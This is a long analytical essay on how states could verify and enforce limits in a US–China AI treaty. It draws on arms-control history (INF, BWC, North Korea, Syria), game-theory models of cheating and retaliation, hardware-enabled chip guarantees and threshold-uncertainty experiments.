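Forbidden research needs fewer chips than training does, so people may be the main source of evidence about it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research. Some would help find covert projects, while others would monitor organisations already considered high-risk. Its ranking of these methods is an informal judgement of costs and benefits, since no government has tried to verify a ban on AI research.

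Combining several weak detection methods can improve the chance of catching a breakout in time. If three methods each have a 12% chance and fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 32%. The chance is lower if a cheat can defeat two of them with the same trick, such as moving the work to an undeclared site. A treaty would therefore benefit most from methods that fail for different reasons. For example, an electrician who worked at a hidden data centre might report it even if a power meter wouldn't detect it.

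### What inspections give away

A state may refuse inspections even if it means to comply. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that an arms race is expensive, so rivals should often be able to agree on a cheaper arrangement that leaves them equally secure, yet they seldom do. Their main explanation is that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack, and often no level of monitoring does both. They show in an appendix that their main results hold whether one side or both might arm.

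AI inspections could be especially revealing. To show that it had declared all its data centres, China would have to tell the United States where they were, which would help anyone planning to sabotage them. Inspectors might also learn how its armed forces use AI. Unlike missile inspectors, who can't take the weapons they count, inspectors with access to a model's weights might be able to copy the entire model.

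Gan's model counts only the resources used for monitoring, so the exposure of secrets would be an additional loss. At the start of the pause, monitoring takes 0.86 of the 1.5 that each state gains from cooperation, leaving 0.64. If inspections also revealed secrets worth more than that to either state, that state would refuse the agreement. If the secrets were worth 0.3, it would accept at first, but cooperation could be sustained only until about month 12 instead of month 18.9.

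It is also hard to keep inspections narrow when the same technology has both civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe in *Dual Use Deception* how states may want to limit competition in a military technology without giving up its valuable civilian uses. A large data centre might serve both shoppers and military planners, so inspectors checking one kind of work could end up seeing both.

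Privacy-preserving checks might change this. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that works roughly as follows:

1. While a data centre runs, its chips or network equipment produce a short code for each piece of data or software. The code reveals nothing about the contents but would not match if anyone later changed them.
2. The state hands these codes to the other side.
3. For a check, it sends the original data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both states built and guard together.
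4. The neutral data centre confirms that the data match the codes, then runs the other side's tests, which can also be secret.
5. Only the results come out, for example that a training run stayed below the limit.

The other side would learn whether the state had complied but would not see its AI model. If this worked, states would have much less reason to refuse checks on declared computations. The two governments would still have to believe that nobody had broken into the neutral data centre, which would be a very attractive target. Cheaper and less revealing checks would also help in Gan's model, because they would take away less of the gain from cooperation.

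But such checks would not hide where a country's data centres are, and they reveal nothing about sites the state has not declared. Harack and colleagues suggest studying whether armed forces could keep some monitored chips in containers and move them to undisclosed places, which might reassure a general who feared an attack. The other side would have to be sure that every container had a monitor, because a container of 100 chips is almost impossible to find from outside.

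### Missiles and germs

The Biological Weapons Convention's lack of inspections helped the Soviet Union hide its weapons programme for years. In 1979 dozens of people died of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk after spores escaped from a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the convention gave other countries no right to inspect the site. Defectors eventually exposed the programme, according to Wasil and colleagues. The first important one left in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect. The window for responding to a violation of an AI treaty may be a few months, so a discovery that late would be useless.

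Governments later tried to add inspections. The United States rejected the proposed method because it feared that inspectors would expose companies' proprietary information, which is close to the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that states sometimes accept stricter inspections. Its inspectors can arrive within 12 hours of notice, and the host country cannot refuse them. Either power could apparently refuse inspectors under the AI treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted.

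The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors counted the missiles at declared bases, watched crews destroy them and could return at short notice. Each country also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The United States set up the On-Site Inspection Agency in 1988 to carry out its part. Harack and colleagues say new ways of verifying missiles helped make the treaty possible.

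The comparison shows that inspections help, but it is not a fair test of how much. Missiles are large and come out of known factories, while a biologist can work on a forbidden germ in an ordinary laboratory, so inspectors might have missed much of the Soviet biological programme even with a right to visit. The politics also differed. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty after a domestic political change, such as a new leader taking power, can open the way to arms control. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power two years before the INF Treaty. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the related point that both sides have to be open to a deal before anyone can usefully work out how to enforce it.

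AI chips resemble missiles, since inspectors can count them as they leave a factory. New algorithms are more like germ weapons, because a small group can work on them almost anywhere. A treaty that mainly limited chips and large training runs could copy much from the INF Treaty. A ban on research would have to rely more on informants, as the world did with the Soviet biological weapons programme.

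The INF Treaty's on-site inspections ended in 2001, after the parties had destroyed their missiles. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a new missile that the treaty prohibited. Russia denied it, and inspectors could no longer be sent to check. The two governments argued for five years, until the United States withdrew in 2019, as HCSS (2024) notes.

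## Is punishment for cheating credible?

In 2019, the United States responded to Russia's alleged cheating on the INF Treaty by leaving the treaty and ceasing to comply with it, the simplest penalty open to any party. A government tempted to cheat on an AI treaty has to consider how much such a penalty would hurt it and whether the other side would really impose it.

### How repetition can enforce a promise

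In a prisoner's dilemma that two states play only once, neither can punish the other. Suppose they play it every year, with the earlier payoffs of T = 4, C = 3 and R = 2. Both adopt a strategy called a grim trigger, promising to restrain themselves until one races and then to race forever. A state that cheats gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year. If it values each year nine tenths as much as the one before, the later losses add up to 9, so it complies. It would cheat only if it valued next year less than half as much as this year.

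Milder threats can also work. Under "tit for tat", each state copies what the other did last time. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of two rivals that might leave each other's spy satellites alone because either could shoot down the other's in reply.

Threats to punish cheating fail if the victim can no longer retaliate, as in Fearon's example of the gunslingers. A rival's decisive advance in AI could leave a state unable to retaliate.

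### When one advance can end the game

Abraham and colleagues include this possibility in the repeated version of their model for RAND. In each round, each state chooses between caution and racing. With probability p, AGI does not arrive and they play again. Otherwise AGI arrives, the states receive the payoffs described earlier, and the game ends. If either state races, both race in every later round.

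Take the earlier example in which being first is worth A = 10, being second B = 2, and the danger from racing c = 1. A cautious state has a chance of x = 0.25 of beating a racing one. The payoffs are then T = 7, C = 6 and R = 5. Assume for now that the states earn nothing before AGI arrives. If both always hold back, each expects 6, however long AGI takes. A state that cheats gets 7 if AGI arrives in that same round, and expects 5 if it arrives later, when both are racing. Cheating is therefore worth

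7(1 − p) + 5p = 7 − 2p,

which is less than 6 only if p is above one half. In general, the threat deters cheating if

p > 1 − c / [(0.5 − x)(A − B)].

If being first were worth 42 instead of 10, p would have to be above 0.9. If c were above 2, the states would be in an assurance game and would not need the threat.

A round is the time a cheat has before the other side reacts. If AGI has a 3% chance of arriving in any month, the other side has about 23 months to react before p falls to one half. At 10% a month it has about six and a half months, and at 20% about three. Governments can take years over a trade dispute and still impose a useful penalty, but taking years to punish cheating on an AI treaty would be much too slow.

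The other side may also fail to notice the violation. If it has a chance d of discovering the cheating in each round, the threat works only when

pd > 1 − p.

With p at 0.9, d has to be above 11%. With p at 0.6, it has to be above 67%.

Abraham and colleagues keep p constant, but acknowledge that AGI might become more likely as knowledge accumulates. If it does, an agreement could collapse long before AGI is close. Suppose p is 0.9 now, but both governments know that it will fall below one half in round five and stay there. Both will race from round five onwards whatever happens earlier. The threat to race in round five therefore can't deter either from racing in round four, so they race then too. The same reasoning applies to round three, and so on back to the present.

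Fearon attaches little importance to this kind of unravelling, because it depends on both sides knowing exactly when the end will come. Suppose p is 0.9 and each round without AGI has a 20% chance of being followed by the final stage of open racing. Keeping the agreement is then worth about 5.4 and cheating 5.2, so neither side cheats. The same is true as long as the chance is below about 44%. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive can therefore help to preserve an agreement, and a breakthrough that made the timing obvious could end it.

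States also earn something from ordinary AI while they wait. Abraham and colleagues find that if mutual restraint earns states more in each round than mutual racing, they can sustain it whenever p is high enough. In the example, if a state earns 1 a round under mutual restraint or by racing alone, and nothing when both race, p only has to be above 0.38.

But racing might earn more, because customers pay for better products. Suppose restraint earns 1 a round and racing earns 1.1, whether one state races or both do. The threat then works only if p is between about 0.56 and 0.89. If p is lower, AGI is so near that cheating is worth the risk, and if p is higher, AGI is so distant that the extra income matters more than the eventual danger. If racing earned 1.2 a round, the threat wouldn't work at any value of p. A treaty should therefore be easier to enforce if it leaves companies plenty of profitable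 work that doesn't bring AGI closer. Scher and colleagues' draft leaves some by letting people keep using existing models.

### Would the victim retaliate?

A state that faces a racer in a prisoner's dilemma does better by racing too, since R is greater than S, and to that extent the threat to punish cheating is credible. But both states would do better by returning to restraint, so the cheat can propose a fresh start and the victim has good reason to accept. If the cheat expects this, the threat deters it less. In the example without interim earnings, if the states would return to restraint after two rounds of racing, the threat works only when p is above 0.62. If they would return after one round, it never works.

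A penalty that benefits the victim avoids this problem. For example, the violator might have to stop its large training runs for a round while the victim continued its own. This would put the victim ahead, so it would have no reason to end the penalty early. But the violator has to accept the penalty, and in the example it would do so only if p were at least two thirds. If p were lower, the violator would prefer to keep racing, even if the victim raced too and repeated the demand in the next round.

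Sanctions let the victim punish cheating while still observing the treaty's limits itself, though it loses trade and needs other countries to join in. Sabotage, the penalty that supporters of deterrence favour, adds a risk of war. Some scholars of international law doubt that penalties do much good. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, call them the managerial school. They argue that states mostly break treaties because the terms are vague, the government lacks the means to comply, or circumstances have changed, so other parties should clarify the rules and offer help. Retaliation, in their view, is expensive, often hurts countries that did nothing wrong, and may provoke more retaliation.

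A proportionate response makes sense for a late report or a badly kept register of chips. The case for it is weaker when a secret training run could bring the violator a large advantage. Downs and colleagues argue that a penalty must take away at least as much as the violator gained, even if that seems out of proportion to the harm done. By that standard, answering one forbidden run with another might be too weak.

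### North Korea

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose board can report a violator to the UN Security Council. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, but its inspection agreement took effect only in April 1992, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet On DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2003). Inspectors could not confirm that it had declared all its nuclear material, and it refused them access to sites connected with nuclear waste. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the agency's board found it in breach.

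The inspectors had exposed the problem within a year, although they did not know how much material was missing. The response was much weaker. On 11 May the Security Council voted only "to invite" North Korea to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining, according to a United Nations account. American diplomats persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 the two countries agreed that North Korea would freeze its known plutonium plants in return for energy aid. Inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze, but in 2002 the IAEA still could not verify the original declaration.

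That deal broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors on New Year's Eve and announced on 10 January that it was leaving the treaty at once, as *North Korea Withdraws From NPT* (2003) reports. According to Disarmament Diplomacy, North Korea claimed it had already served all but one day of the required three months' notice in 1993. In its announcement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Text of North Korea’s Statement on NPT Withdrawal*, North Korea complained that the IAEA was threatening it with UN sanctions.

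North Korea had also answered talk of sanctions with a threat of war, according to RFE/RL (2003). Two days later, RFE/RL reported that American officials seemed convinced that military action would cause unacceptable casualties. According to PBS NewsHour's *IAEA Sends North Korea Nuclear Issue to U.N. Security Council* (2003), the IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council in February, but there was still no strong response by the end of April. North Korea tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009. The Council imposed sanctions after those tests, according to the International Peace Institute (2010), more than 13 years after the first finding of a breach.

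The penalty came too late to prevent a bomb, and by then North Korea had become more dangerous to punish. The 1994 deal also shows how tempting it is to renegotiate, since North Korea received aid for keeping part of a promise it had already made. American negotiators could reply that the deal kept inspectors at the plutonium plants for eight years and avoided a war that might have killed a great many people.

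The countries trying to coerce North Korea were far stronger than it was and still hesitated, so the United States and China would probably be even more reluctant to use force against each other. But either could resume its own AI programme without the Security Council's permission. The North Korean case is therefore a reason to doubt threats of sanctions and force, but less of a reason to doubt the threat to start racing again.

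### Treaties that ask little

Unlike North Korea, most states comply with most of their treaties. The managerial school takes this as evidence that agreements can work without much punishment. Downs and colleagues object that governments choose which treaties to sign and may avoid those they would be tempted to break. They compare the managerial school's reasoning to that of a school official who hears that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes than others and concludes that rehearsals are useless, when those orchestras may have switched to easier music.

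Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would without it. To show how depth affects the punishment needed, they imagine two countries that each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement. To sustain a 5% cut, each country has to threaten two periods of retaliation. Even a threat of permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of only about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement as cuts deepen.

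Cold War arms control mostly looks shallow by this measure. SALT II, signed in 1979, let the superpowers increase their land-based missiles with multiple warheads by 40% by 1985. The INF Treaty went much deeper, but Downs and colleagues hesitate to say it succeeded without enforcement, because the Soviet political system that would have built the missiles soon disappeared.

The Washington Naval Treaty was deep, and its parties cheated. It limited converted aircraft carriers to 33,000 tons, but two American carriers displaced about 36,000. Japan's violations were more systematic, and it hid many of them. The United States missed most of these, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about. Since Scher and colleagues cite this treaty as a precedent for their very low ceiling on training, they need to explain why governments would enforce that ceiling better.

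World trade is a more encouraging example. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that had broken the rules could veto retaliation, and the members authorised it only once. When governments agreed to deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, which authorises retaliation unless every member objects. Downs and colleagues think the deeper commitments would have been impossible otherwise. The draft AI treaty's executive council acts only by consensus, which is closer to GATT's rule. The treaty's drafters could reverse that rule for penalties, so that a violator could not block them.

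This does not prove that deep treaties always need heavy penalties, because nobody can observe what states would have done without an agreement, as Downs and colleagues admit.

### A long future makes bargaining harder

Repeated interaction deters cheating best when states care about the long term. Fearon argues that this concern also gives them a reason to delay signing.

In his model, two states first bargain over which of two agreements to adopt, and each prefers a different one. Both lose something every year until one gives way. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation ends for good if either state cheats. If they expect an agreement to last, its terms matter more, so each holds out longer.

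Let g be the yearly difference to a state between the better and the worse agreement, k the yearly cost to each of having none, and r the rate at which they discount the future. The two states divide benefits worth 1 a year. If they don't settle at once, the average delay in Fearon's basic model is

g / [r(1 + 2k − g)].

Once they have signed, a state whose share of the benefits is z will comply if the other side can detect and answer cheating within

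ln[(a + k)/(a − z)] / r,

where a is the yearly gain from cheating. In one of Fearon's examples, the winner of the bargaining gets all the benefits (g = 1) and k is 5. The table adds the assumption that a is 6 and shows how long the other side has to catch the loser, which is the state more tempted to cheat.

| Yearly discount rate | Average delay before agreement | Time to detect and answer cheating |
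|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 years | 30 years |
| 10% | 1 year | 6 years |
| 50% | 10 weeks | 15 months |
| 200% | Under 3 weeks | Under 4 months |

A high discount rate might mean that leaders are impatient, or that they expect events to overtake the agreement soon. Governments that thought AGI was close might sign an AI treaty quickly and then be unable to enforce it, while those that thought it was far away could enforce a treaty easily but might argue for years about its terms. Fearon cautions that long delays are only one possible outcome of the model, and that states may settle at once, particularly if they can split the difference or if one solution stands out.

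The early Cold War arms race fits this account. In June 1955 US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting enough in return. He wanted to hold out because he expected the Soviets to give way first. Some Americans now make a similar argument about chips.

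Fearon also expects governments not to bargain seriously over an agreement they consider unenforceable, although they may sign something vague for political reasons. Trump's "joint guardrails" could be an example, but the phrase could also be vague because the two governments had only begun to talk.

A shorter agreement lowers the stakes of bargaining, so the United States and China might sign a two-year limit sooner than a permanent one. They would then have to start renewal talks early, because a fixed end date weakens the threat of future punishment.

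### Building enforcement into chips

States might depend less on threats if cheating were physically difficult. In game theory, a "commitment device" is something that leaves a player worse off if it breaks its word. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose putting one in every powerful AI chip. A small extra processor, sealed in with the chip, would check the chip's work against agreed rules. It could prove to other countries what the chip had done, or stop the chip from breaking the rules. If someone tried to open the seal, the device would disable itself.

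If the devices worked, no government would have to decide whether to punish a forbidden training run, because the run would not start. A state that cheated would have to use older chips or break the devices, which would slow it down. In the example from the RAND model, suppose the delay raised a cautious state's chance of beating a lone racer from 25% to 40%. The racer's payoff would fall from 7 to 5.8, below the 6 it gets from mutual restraint. Neither state would then want to cheat on a partner that complied, even if AGI might arrive in the next round.

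Aarne and Petrie describe several ways a state could defeat the system. It could corrupt the factory that makes the devices, tamper with chips in its data centres, or move chips to a secret site to work on them. It could also stockpile ordinary chips. The world already has about 20 million frontier AI chips without such a device, so the system would take years to cover most computing power unless governments also registered or retired the old chips.

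Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors thoroughly test one in every thousand devices, chosen at random, to catch any that have been compromised. If a state had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. With 100, the chance would fall to about 10%. A large secret training run would need thousands of chips, so sampling should usually expose it. But a thief might need only one compromised device to copy a powerful model out of the system, and sampling would almost certainly miss that device.

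Each government would also have to trust the design, as with chips that meter their own use. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards. The two countries could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. Or each could supply its own processor, and the chip would run only if both gave the same answer. Aarne and Petrie think such redundancy might raise the extra cost from perhaps 5% to 10% of the chip's price, which seems small beside the cost of an arms race.

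Even so, they assume that retaliation will deter any attack on the system if inspectors can detect it. A government that found its rival breaking open thousands of chips would face the same choice as the Security Council in 1993. It would probably have more time to act, because the rival would still have to get the chips working again and then finish its training run.

A state could also renounce the treaty openly and make chips without the device in its own factories. That would take China a long time if it is as far behind in chipmaking as Bessent says, but the delay would shrink as its factories improved. The United States designs most of the leading chips but relies on Taiwan to make them, so its freedom to leave would depend partly on whether Taiwanese factories would supply such chips.

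## When does a red line hold?

A tamper-proof chip can enforce a limit only after governments have chosen one, and some limits are much easier to keep than others. A red line, whether a shared prohibition or a threat, can itself be a commitment device. It binds a state only if that state would lose something by violating the prohibition or failing to carry out its threat.

### When nobody knows where the danger is

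Sometimes the threat of disaster is enough to make a red line hold. Suppose two states would each lose 20 in a disaster, and either would gain 3 by taking one more step in AI development. If both know that this step would cause the disaster, neither takes it. In such a case, as Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, "nature herself enforces" the agreement.

Now suppose the danger point is equally likely to be at any of ten steps. The first step has a one-in-ten chance of causing the disaster, so each state's expected loss from the disaster is 2. A state that takes the step gains 3, so it goes ahead, even though the two states' combined expected loss is 4. If there were only six possible danger points, each state's expected loss from the first step would be about 3.3, and neither would take it.

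A state that got through the early steps safely would become more careful. After four safe steps, six possible danger points remain, and the next step is no longer worth the risk. But there is a 40% chance that disaster would have struck by then. Two states deciding together would not take even the first step.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this reasoning on 400 students at a German university, who played in groups of ten for real money. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold number, every member lost a further sum. Each student first proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding, and then chose once how many chips to buy.

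| What was uncertain | Threshold | Loss to each player | Average chips bought | Result in ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | €15 | 151 | Eight avoided the loss |
| The loss | 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | All ten avoided it |
| The threshold | 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | All suffered it; one had a 7% chance of escape |
| Both | 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | All suffered it; three had a 9% to 20% chance of escape |

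Uncertainty about the severity of the disaster made no significant difference, but uncertainty about the threshold that would trigger it ruined cooperation. Students who didn't know the threshold pledged slightly more chips than those who did (15.8 each on average, compared with 14.7 when nothing was uncertain), but then bought about half as many. Each member of such a group would have gone home with €30 if everyone had bought all 20 chips, and with €20 if everyone had bought only the cheap ones.

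In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) predicted that cooperation would fail once the range of possible thresholds was wider than about 16 chips. Beyond that width, an expensive chip costs its buyer more than it is worth. The chip costs €0.95, after the €0.05 that comes back. If the range is ten chips wide and the group's total is already in it, one more chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the range is 20 chips wide, one more chip is worth only €0.75. Barrett and Dannenberg compared five ranges, with 100 students in each.

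| Threshold | Value to the buyer of one more expensive chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Decisive if the group is one short | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None | 18% |

The results in the first and last rows match those of 2012 and may come from the same sessions. The other six groups in the second row had at least a 30% chance of escape. When the range was only ten chips wider, no group escaped.

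These students chose only once, whereas governments can watch each other and adjust. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which 240 people played in groups of six over ten rounds. Groups that knew the threshold had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss on average, and groups that faced a very wide range had a 42% chance. Other groups began with the wide range and received an unexpected warning halfway through. A warning that narrowed the range to within 30% of its middle value did not help (the average chance was 38%). One that narrowed it to within 10% raised the average to 61%, though with ten groups of each kind the improvement could be due to chance. Only two of those ten groups contributed enough to be completely safe, which required $22 of each player's $40.

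### What the experiments suggest about AI

Governments know much less about AI than these players knew about their game. Experts disagree about where a dangerous threshold might lie, what units to measure it in, and whether there is one at all. Laboratory groups have had particular trouble cooperating when they did not even know how likely each possible threshold was. Better tests of AI models would reduce the uncertainty, but if the experiments are a guide, a modest reduction might not improve cooperation.

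However, in Barrett and Dannenberg's theory, the uncertainty that players can tolerate grows in proportion to what they stand to lose. A loss of €150 instead of €15 would sustain cooperation over a range of nearly 160 chips. If each state in the ten-step example stood to lose 200 instead of 20, the first step would carry an expected loss of 20 for each, and both would stop. Someone who is confident that superintelligence would be catastrophic has reason to stop without knowing exactly where the threshold is. But a government that sees only a 10% chance that any such threshold exists again faces an expected loss of 2, and takes the step.

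The experiments also leave out rivalry. A student who bought fewer chips kept more money but gained no power over the others, whereas a state that stops short of the danger may be overtaken by its rival. That makes restraint harder than it was in the laboratory. But two governments can bargain for months and retaliate against a cheat, which ten strangers at computers could not do.

Even if governments don't know how much training is dangerous, they can avoid part of the problem by agreeing on a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so that each knows what the other has promised. The danger alone won't deter a state from crossing that limit, because the first step past it is probably harmless. In the ten-step example, that step brings a gain of 3 and an expected loss of 2, so the other state has to add a penalty of more than 1 to deter it. Barrett and Dannenberg likewise conclude that when the threshold is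 very uncertain, countries need enforcement mechanisms such as trade restrictions.

### Crossing a line in slices

A state can cross a red line gradually. Suppose a full crossing does 10 units of damage to another state. If the victim responds, it undoes the damage but loses 4 units. If it backs down, it suffers the damage and loses 1 more unit in reputation. When the whole crossing comes at once, the victim would lose 11 by backing down and only 4 by responding, so it responds. When the crossing comes in four steps of 2.5, the victim would lose 3.5 by backing down at each step and 4 by responding. A victim that judges each step alone backs down all four times and loses 14 in total.

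Schelling explained the tactic in *Arms and Influence* (1966) with the example of a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in. If nobody objects, he stands up, and then he starts to wade, going a little deeper each time.

In international politics, the usual tool is the fait accompli, in which a state changes the situation without asking and leaves its rival to decide whether to reverse the change. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) defines the term as the repeated use of small faits accomplis to gain influence without provoking major retaliation. In Maass's model, the rival lets a step pass if it would lose more by responding than it expects to save in present and future influence. A state is therefore most likely to try salami tactics when its rival would lose a lot by retaliating, when the step is easy to take and hard to undo,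 and when the state expects further gains that its rival does not fear.

That last condition matters a lot. If a response to the first slice would also stop the other three, the victim in the example should respond once it sees more than a 5% chance of them coming. If responding means a loss of 10, which would still be barely worth accepting to reverse the whole crossing at once, the victim should wait until it is 62% sure. Nuclear powers risk heavy losses when they respond to each other, so an aggressor can gain a lot by making each step look like the final one. Maass notes that such states present their aims as legitimate and limited, or blame private citizens. His cases include Russia's seizure of parts of Georgia and Ukraine, and Russia openly invaded Ukraine three months after his article appeared.

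The political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 seizures of territory by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016 (The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018)). Over roughly that period, states were about nine times more likely to gain territory by a fait accompli than by a threat, according to Maass's summary of Altman's work. Altman's recent book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempts at conquest up to 2024. It finds that states used to start a war and then occupy large territories, whereas they now more often seize a small area and try to avoid war (Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026)). But miscalculated seizures have started many wars since 1945.

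States often challenge a red line where it is unclear. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) finds that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, such as an island between two countries or an unclear stretch of border. This does not show how often clear lines hold, because a list of seizures leaves out the places that nobody tried to take. Altman also studied the Berlin blockade of 1948 and 1949, when each side looked for moves that the other could stop only by firing first. The Soviet Union closed the roads and railways without attacking anyone. The Western powers then flew in supplies, and Soviet forces would have had to shoot down the planes to stop them.

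Altman attributes these failures to four weaknesses in a line, each of which has a counterpart in AI. A line may be arbitrary, like a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, which differs in no obvious way from a ceiling 10% higher. It may be imprecise, like a ban on seeking power. It may be impossible to verify, like a promise about the software in a nuclear bunker. And it may be incomplete, like a ban on letting AI launch weapons that doesn't cover letting it recommend a launch. In work on nuclear proliferation, Altman and Miller similarly ask which limits a state should choose, since a ban on enriching uranium and a ban on nuclear tests leave different gaps for a government building a bomb to exploit.

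Altman's theory assumes that states hesitate to use force first. South Asian Voices' *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics* argues that the theory fails to explain conflicts between India and Pakistan because neither state hesitates to do so. The United States and China have been far more cautious with each other, but nobody knows whether they would treat covert sabotage of a data centre as a use of force.

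Slicing is also easier with AI than with land, because a developer may cross a line through ordinary improvement of its products, whereas an army does not cross a border by accident. If a treaty's parties tolerated 25 successive breaches of a compute ceiling, each raising the effective limit by 10%, the limit would end up nearly eleven times as high. When a prohibition applies to both states, both may be slicing at once, which leaves neither with much reason to complain about the other.

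Making a response less damaging to the victim that carries it out would help more than making it harsher. In the example, the victim responds to a slice if doing so lowers its own payoff by less than 3.5. A treaty could therefore provide small penalties for small breaches, such as a cut in next year's permitted training, instead of relying only on measures so drastic that nobody would use them over a 10% excess. It could also count breaches together, so that the fourth slice draws the same response as one large crossing.

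### Does a public threat bind its maker?

The victim in the example accepted each slice because backing down added only 1 to its losses. If its leader had staked enough prestige on the line to raise that figure to 2, the victim would lose 4.5 by accepting a slice and 4 by responding, so it would respond every time. Political scientists call this added loss an audience cost, the penalty a leader suffers at home or abroad for failing to carry out a public threat or promise.

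Fearon modelled these costs in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). In his model, two governments in a public crisis each wait for the other to give way, and retreating does more political damage the longer the crisis lasts. The government for which this damage grows faster is less likely to back down, and its opponent knows this. Fearon suggested that democracies might therefore signal their intentions more clearly. But if the damage from retreating grows large enough on both sides, neither government can retreat and they fight.

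Audience costs are difficult to find in history, because leaders who expect them avoid making empty threats. Michael Tomz used surveys instead in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). He told more than a thousand American adults about a country that invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president stayed out from the start. In another, he threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher in the second version, although the invasion succeeded in both. Disapproval also grew the further the president escalated before backing down, and Tomz found some evidence that people were worried about the country's reputation.

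Later research gives reasons to expect less from this in practice. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) examined real crises and found that leaders usually keep their threats vague, and that the public cares more about the policy than about consistency. *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (Levendusky and Horowitz, 2012) found that a president can escape much of the blame by saying that new information changed his mind. *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger, 2016) argued that some of the disapproval is for making the threat at all. A president faces that disapproval even if he responds when the red line is crossed, so it gives him no reason to follow through.

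In a dispute about AI, a leader could easily find new information to justify backing down. A president who had promised to act if China trained a model above some limit could say that intelligence agencies now considered the model harmless, and few voters could tell whether this was true. Voters also might not notice if a model exceeded the limit by 10%. A public threat is more binding if it refers to an event that ordinary people would recognise.

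Chinese leaders face no competitive elections, but Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that elites in many authoritarian states can punish their leaders. This makes a threat more credible only if foreigners can see that the elite has that power. American officials might find this hard to judge in a leadership as closed as Xi's.

Promises to keep a shared prohibition may create audience costs too. In a survey experiment, *Promises or Policies?* (2014), Stephen Chaudoin found that people with firm views on trade cared little whether a policy broke an international agreement, while those without them cared more. Most voters probably have no firm view about compute limits, so they might object if a leader broke a promise to keep them. But Trump tells his supporters that regulation would give China the lead, and those he convinces might applaud him for breaking such a promise.

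### Syria's chemical weapons

The best-known recent red line began as a threat and became a prohibition. On 20 August 2012 President Barack Obama said that his calculations about Syria's civil war would change if he saw "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". In *Crossing the Red Line*, Robinson, Diehl and Pack treat this as a threat to retaliate. But Obama did not say what he would do, and "a whole bunch" suggested that moving or using a small amount might not cross the line.

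The first reported attacks were small. In June 2013 the White House concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin, a nerve agent, several times and had killed 100 to 150 people. It responded with more support for the rebels, much less than many had expected. On 21 August an attack on the suburbs of Damascus killed far more people, 1,429 by the American government's count, though other counts were lower. Obama decided to strike. Then Britain's Parliament voted against taking part, and on 31 August he announced that he would first ask Congress for approval, which it seemed likely to refuse.

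Polls showed that more Americans opposed a strike than supported it, so domestic opinion gave Obama little reason to carry out his threat. Retreating may have hurt him, but attacking would have too. Jeffrey Goldberg's *The Obama Doctrine* (2016) reports that Obama was proud of the decision and rejected the idea of bombing a country to protect his credibility.

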